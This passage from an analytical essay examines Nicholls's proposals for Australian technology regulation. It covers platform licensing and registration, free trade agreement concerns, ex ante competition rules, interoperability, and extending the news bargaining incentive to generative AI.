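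This is a good answer as long as the domestic rules are compatible with the EU's. If Australian law simply prohibits discriminatory hiring, the Sydney company can use its European test results as evidence that it complies, and a second regime costs it little. The cost rises if Australia writes its own detailed rules that conflict with or duplicate the EU's. Bentley's argument is much stronger against a separate Australian rulebook than against the general principles that Nicholls prefers.

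The number of Australian companies that sell AI products in Europe also matters, but neither Bentley nor Nicholls gave a figure. A local recruiter with no European customers would gain nothing from EU paperwork, but its job applicants might, because a company's duties in Europe do not oblige it to test the version it uses in Australia.

Bentley also gave a reason to wait, describing the foreign laws as "an international test environment on public display". Australia has since seen the EU miss its deadlines for standards and postpone the high-risk duties. Seeing those delays was a benefit of waiting, but Australians went without equivalent protection in the meantime.

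### What he left open

Nicholls wanted businesses to have "clear and predictable guardrails", but his middle course is too vague to provide them, because quite different policies would fit his description. He did not say which uses of AI would be risky enough to need extra duties, what the penalties would be, which regulator would enforce the rules, or whether Parliament would need to pass a new law.

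The choice of regulator matters as much as the wording of the rules. Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, which began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Australian regulators could be similarly overstretched if they had to check AI across the whole economy without more staff or expertise.

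Nicholls's middle course lacks much of the detail needed to apply it to the hiring tool. It is unclear whether an employer would have to test the tool before using it or would only face a claim afterwards. The EU classes recruitment as high-risk, so companies there know that duties are coming and when. In the UK, the employer must comply with equality law and answers to the existing regulators.

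## How firmly would he bind large technology companies?

Nicholls is much stricter and more specific about large digital platforms than about AI in general. In February 2026 he proposed that platforms should need a licence to operate in Australia, and that a regulator could take it away. He also wants competition rules that bind the most powerful firms before they do anything wrong. Most of this concerns social media, and little of it would apply to a company that only makes AI.

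### A licence to operate

Nicholls (2026) made the licensing proposal in *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology*. His starting point was that Australia licenses or registers companies in other sectors the economy depends on, including banking, energy, broadcasting and construction. He called the lack of a similar requirement for digital platforms "a profound anomaly".

It can be hard to know whom to sue. Suppose an American parent company runs a social network, an Irish subsidiary signs the contracts with users, and an Australian subsidiary sells advertising in Sydney. The Australian subsidiary can argue that it does not control the service, and the parent can argue that it did nothing in Australia. Courts can reject both arguments, but this takes a long time. Nicholls pointed to the privacy commissioner's action against Meta over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained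 Facebook users' data. The case was settled in 2024, nine years after the harm occurred in 2015.

He also cited the ACCC's case against Valve, an American seller of computer games, but that case gives his argument less support. Valve argued that Australian consumer law did not apply to it, lost in 2016, and lost its appeal in 2017. Australian law can evidently apply to a foreign company without a licensing scheme, so a licence would mainly save time and make penalties easier to collect.

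Under his proposal, each corporate group would designate a principal entity, which would be liable by statute for what the related companies do. The law would also apply expressly to conduct abroad that has effects in Australia. He thinks Parliament could pass such a law under its constitutional powers over telecommunications, corporations and trade.

It is less clear who would need a licence. The February report is about digital platforms in general. On BarNet Open Law's *Ruminants* podcast a few months later, Nicholls combined two existing definitions: a company would need a licence if it was both a content service provider under the Telecommunications Act and a social media service under the Online Safety Act. In July he gave evidence to a royal commission on antisemitism and again focused on social media. According to Dowling (2026), in *Royal commission told US politics and Elon Musk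 are fuelling online hate*, he told it that a platform should have to do four things to get a licence:

- register with the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications;
- nominate an Australian entity with a local address;
- file a certificate showing that it could pay any penalties enforced in Australia;
- designate its principal entity.

The February report also proposes continuing licence conditions. The government is drafting a digital duty of care. The University of Queensland (2026) explained that it would require online providers to look for risks of harm in their services and take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. Nicholls supports the duty but thinks it will stay abstract unless a regulator can check compliance and punish failures, so he would write it into the licence. Platforms would have to assess risks, maintain adequate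 staff and systems, report on what they do, offer users human review and redress, and remain fit to hold a licence. Financial services and broadcasting licensees already work under similar conditions.

Penalties would increase in steps, ending with suspension or revocation. At the royal commission he described the final step as blocking the platform in Australia. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Hearing Day 3* (2026) lists his report and CV as exhibits, followed by 27 Federal Court decisions in cases against the internet providers Telstra and TPG. In most of them, film, television or music companies asked the court to make providers block piracy sites, so he probably had court-ordered blocking in mind.

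Blocking Instagram would be much harder politically than blocking a piracy site, because millions of Australians use it for ordinary purposes and many small businesses advertise there. Meta would know that a regulator was reluctant to block it, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on the smaller penalties. Rintoul reported in *Holocaust jokes ‘normalised’ on apps but policing tech giants remains tough* that Nicholls also wanted senior technology managers to be personally liable. This may be more useful, because a regulator could pursue a manager without cutting off any users.

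Nicholls has described two different licences. The one in the report comes with continuous supervision and would be one of the strictest things he has proposed. On the podcast, he said the government might charge a dollar for a licence that lasts forever. The company's only obligation would be to have an Australian entity that can sue and be sued and that is responsible for everything the company supplies in the country. This lighter licence would add almost no new rules about how platforms behave, but it would make the existing rules easier to enforce.

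He argued that other countries have shown licensing to be feasible, and that their economies are still innovative. He cited the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, two British statutes on online safety and digital competition, and laws in Japan and South Korea. As he described them, these laws require registration, designate the most important platforms, and impose transparency duties, audits and large fines. But a social network doesn't need a regulator's permission before it opens in Britain or the EU. These laws are good evidence that a government can impose strict duties on big platforms, but weaker evidence that it can require a licence and revoke it.

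### Suing over a deepfake advertisement

Nicholls's main example on the podcast was Norman Swan, an Australian doctor and broadcaster. Scammers use deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate a real person, to make Swan appear to recommend treatments he would never endorse. Nicholls also mentioned Andrew Forrest, a mining billionaire who has had to sue in the United States over deepfakes that showed him promoting cryptocurrency scams. Few Australians could afford to sue there, and those who did would also face Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post.

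With a licensing scheme, Swan's case might go like this:

1. He looks up the platform's licence and finds the Australian entity that is responsible for it.
2. He sues that entity in an Australian court. It cannot answer that a related company in Ireland or California runs the advertising system, because it is liable for the whole group's services in Australia.
3. He proves that the platform broke Australian law by carrying the advertisement.
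4. If he wins, the entity pays. If it refuses, the regulator can take action against the licence.

The licence would not help Swan at the third step, because the platform could still argue that the scammer misled people and that the platform only carried the video. Swan would know whom to sue and where, but he might not have a case. He also could not use the licence against the company whose software generated the fake, unless that company also ran the platform.

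Another of Nicholls's examples shows a similar limit. In 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, tried to make X remove a video of a knife attack on a bishop in a Sydney church. According to Nicholls, the court found a sufficient connection with Australia but decided that X had acted reasonably by blocking the video there, even though anyone could still watch it by disguising their location with a VPN. A licence would probably not have changed the result, because the court's difficulty was how far an Australian order should reach.

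### The free trade agreement

Nicholls said the government rejected licensing on 13 April 2026, in its response to Delia Rickard's review of the Online Safety Act. He said the review had recommended licensing so that platforms would have a presence in Australia. The government accepted Rickard's recommendation of a duty of care. Nicholls said it rejected licensing because a licence might cause problems under Australia's free trade agreement with the United States.

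He called this "a very, very conservative approach" and thought the government needed "a little bit of backbone". He argued that a licence would not single out American firms, because it would also apply to TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, and to any Australian social network that became large enough to matter. He also said the United States had itself breached the agreement by imposing tariffs, though he accepted that the agreement was still in place.

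The point about TikTok is a good answer to a complaint of discrimination. But Dowling reported that the agreement bars Australia from forcing American companies operating there to hold an Australian address. If so, requiring one could still draw a complaint, even though TikTok would need one too. A local entity is the core of Nicholls's proposal, so he would need to show that the rule doesn't cover this kind of licence or that an exception applies, and he did neither on the podcast.

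He has a better case that the government could accept some risk of a trade dispute. In early 2026 an American trade group whose members include Google and Meta told Treasury that making platforms pay for news could also breach the agreement, according to UTS (2026). The government went ahead with the payments. That complaint may rest on a different part of the agreement, but the government was evidently willing to annoy the same companies.

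The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion (2026) could still revive the idea by recommending licensing in its final report, due on 18 December. But to adopt it, the government would have to change its mind about the trade agreement.

### Registration as a first step

In June 2026 Nicholls offered a simpler alternative. Nicholls (2026), in *Supplementary Report*, wrote that people who had read the February report thought there would be more appetite for licensing if it began with an easier step. He proposed registration, on the condition that it secured the same three outcomes:

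- an entity in Australia that can sue or be sued;
- a link between that entity and the products and services provided in Australia;
- an assurance that the entity can afford the consequences of any legal or regulatory action against it.

Each outcome prevents a different way of avoiding payment. Suppose a court orders a platform to pay $50 million. Without the first, there may be no local company to enforce the order against. Without the second, the local company can say that it only sells advertising and is not responsible for the service that caused the harm. Without the third, it can accept responsibility but have only $2 million to pay with.

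Registration would secure most of what the podcast's dollar licence was meant to achieve. It would also require financial capacity, which Nicholls did not mention when he described that licence. But it would not replace the full licence proposed in the February report, which included continuing supervision, conditions based on the duty of care, and a regulator able to revoke permission to operate. None of these follows from the three outcomes. Registration would make a platform easier to sue after it had harmed someone, but would not by itself give a regulator much more power to prevent the harm.

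Registration also fits his foreign precedents better than licensing does. But it does not avoid the trade problem, because the first outcome still requires an entity in Australia, and the agreement may forbid Australia to demand a local address.

Nicholls was still recommending licensing to the royal commission on 1 July, less than three weeks after the supplementary report went into the university's repository. Registration looks like a concession to what he thought the government might accept.

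### Competition rules before a breach

Nicholls's argument for ex ante regulation is older than his licensing proposal and closer to his main field. General competition law works mostly ex post. The ACCC investigates a company after suspecting a breach, then tries to prove the case in court. Ex ante rules would set out in advance what a company with a great deal of market power may not do, and a regulator would monitor its compliance.

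The difference matters because market power can grow while a case is under way. Suppose the owner of an app store pushes its own music service to the top of every search. A rival loses half its subscribers in the first year and closes in the second. The ACCC wins its case in the fifth year and the owner pays a fine, but the rival's customers have already moved. Under an ex ante rule against companies favouring their own services, the regulator could have stepped in during the first year, without having to prove that the conduct had damaged competition.

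On the podcast, Nicholls said that delay also gives companies a reason to test the limits of competition and consumer law if they face trouble only when someone catches them. He thought doing nothing would "absolutely" entrench their market power, although recent changes to merger law had shifted the balance slightly.

At the end of a five-year inquiry, the ACCC also called for regulation to deal with anti-competitive practices and persistent harm to consumers, as Gosby (2025) reported in *ACCC recommends overhaul of digital platform laws*. According to Nicholls, the government committed to an ex ante regime before the last election and was still committed afterwards. At a private workshop in late 2024, he got the impression that drafting was only weeks away. About a year and a half later, he was still waiting for a draft and said he did not know why it had stalled.

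Nicholls does not regard this as radical, because telecommunications law already imposes heavier duties on some firms than on others. A company that sells phone or internet services to the public must join an ombudsman scheme for complaints. One that uses its own network infrastructure, as Telstra and Optus do, also needs an individual carrier licence and has more obligations. Content service providers have only the first tier, a class licence whose rules apply to all of them automatically, and he wants to add a second tier for the biggest providers.

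The comparison is useful but inexact. Large firms need a carrier licence because they tend to own network infrastructure. A rule for platforms would have to measure their importance some other way, such as by revenue or number of users, and someone would have to choose the threshold. Telstra also cannot move its cables out of Australia, whereas a social network can serve Australians from abroad. This makes the telecommunications model harder to apply to platforms, but it also explains why he cares so much about a local entity.

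Ex ante rules can also do harm, because a regulator that decides in advance may forbid something customers like, such as a phone that comes with a good map already installed. Nicholls did not discuss this risk on the podcast. The risk is smaller if the rules apply only to a few firms and cover conduct that the ACCC has already studied, and the ACCC had studied a lot of conduct in its five years of inquiry.

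One possible rule would require interoperability, which means making a service work with its competitors' services. A Telstra customer can phone an Optus customer, so nobody has to join the largest network to reach their friends. Social networks mostly don't work that way. Ian Brown, Chris Marsden and Nicholls compared the EU, British and Australian approaches in a 2025 article, "Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets". According to the abstract in *Research Publications and Outputs*, they consider interoperability an effective remedy for the dominance of digital platforms and find a "curious lack of enforcement" in the 2000s.

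The article extends the argument to AI. Nicholls and his two co-authors say their conclusion explains how regulators can ensure more competition among the largest emerging platforms, "especially AI", and what part interoperability should play. For an AI assistant, that might mean letting people take their saved conversations to a competitor, or letting a rival assistant use the same phone functions as the manufacturer's own. This is the clearest link between AI and his work on market power. Such measures are aimed at competition and would do little to make an AI system safe or unbiased.

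### How far the proposals reach AI

Nicholls says little about licensing AI. The February report's abstract mentions AI once, in the last sentence, where he wrote that the issue is "also critical" for the deployment of AI. He did not say there that AI developers should hold licences. The registration report's abstract mentions AI only in the name of his research centre. On the podcast he talked almost entirely about social media, and AI came up in his argument only through deepfakes.

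The definitions he chose would also have the odd effect of probably treating Meta and OpenAI differently even if they offered much the same chatbot. Under the Online Safety Act, a social media service is one whose main purpose is to let users interact with each other. ChatGPT mainly lets a person interact with a machine, so OpenAI would probably not need a licence for it. Meta would need one for Instagram, and would have to name an Australian entity that could be sued. That entity would answer for everything Meta supplies in the country, presumably including its AI assistant.

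The frontier AI regulator announced in November 2026 will need a way to collect penalties from overseas developers, and a principal entity would help. But Nicholls designed the idea for platforms, so it would be wrong to count it as his policy on AI.

His critical infrastructure submission concerns AI directly, because it listed AI services as a gap in the law. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act imposes duties, such as reporting cyber incidents, on those who run assets the country depends on. The gap is in the Act's "explicit coverage", so the Act may still cover some AI services indirectly, for example as data processing. If Parliament named AI services in the Act, the provider of an AI system that a hospital relies on could have duties in addition to the hospital's. His reasoning was the same as in competition law. He noted that four major amendments between 2021 and 2024 had dealt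 partly with gaps exposed by data breaches at Optus and the health insurer Medibank, and objected that the law was responding after the fact to threats it should have anticipated.

Under the News Bargaining Incentive, large platforms face a charge that they can reduce by making deals with news publishers. In December 2025, Nicholls and four colleagues recommended that the government consider extending it to major generative AI platforms, as well as social media and search. They also wanted it to count a company's entire Australian revenue, which would make it harder to avoid the charge by moving income between subsidiaries. In *How Google could better fund journalism*, Nicholls and Flew had already proposed a levy of less than 2% of platforms' revenue from content services. About 70% of the levy would come from Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

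The recommendation on AI was cautious, since the five authors asked only for "consideration". It would have made AI companies help pay for journalism without regulating how they build or test their systems. The government did not take it up. AI platforms were still excluded when Park (2026) assessed the new laws in August in *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*.
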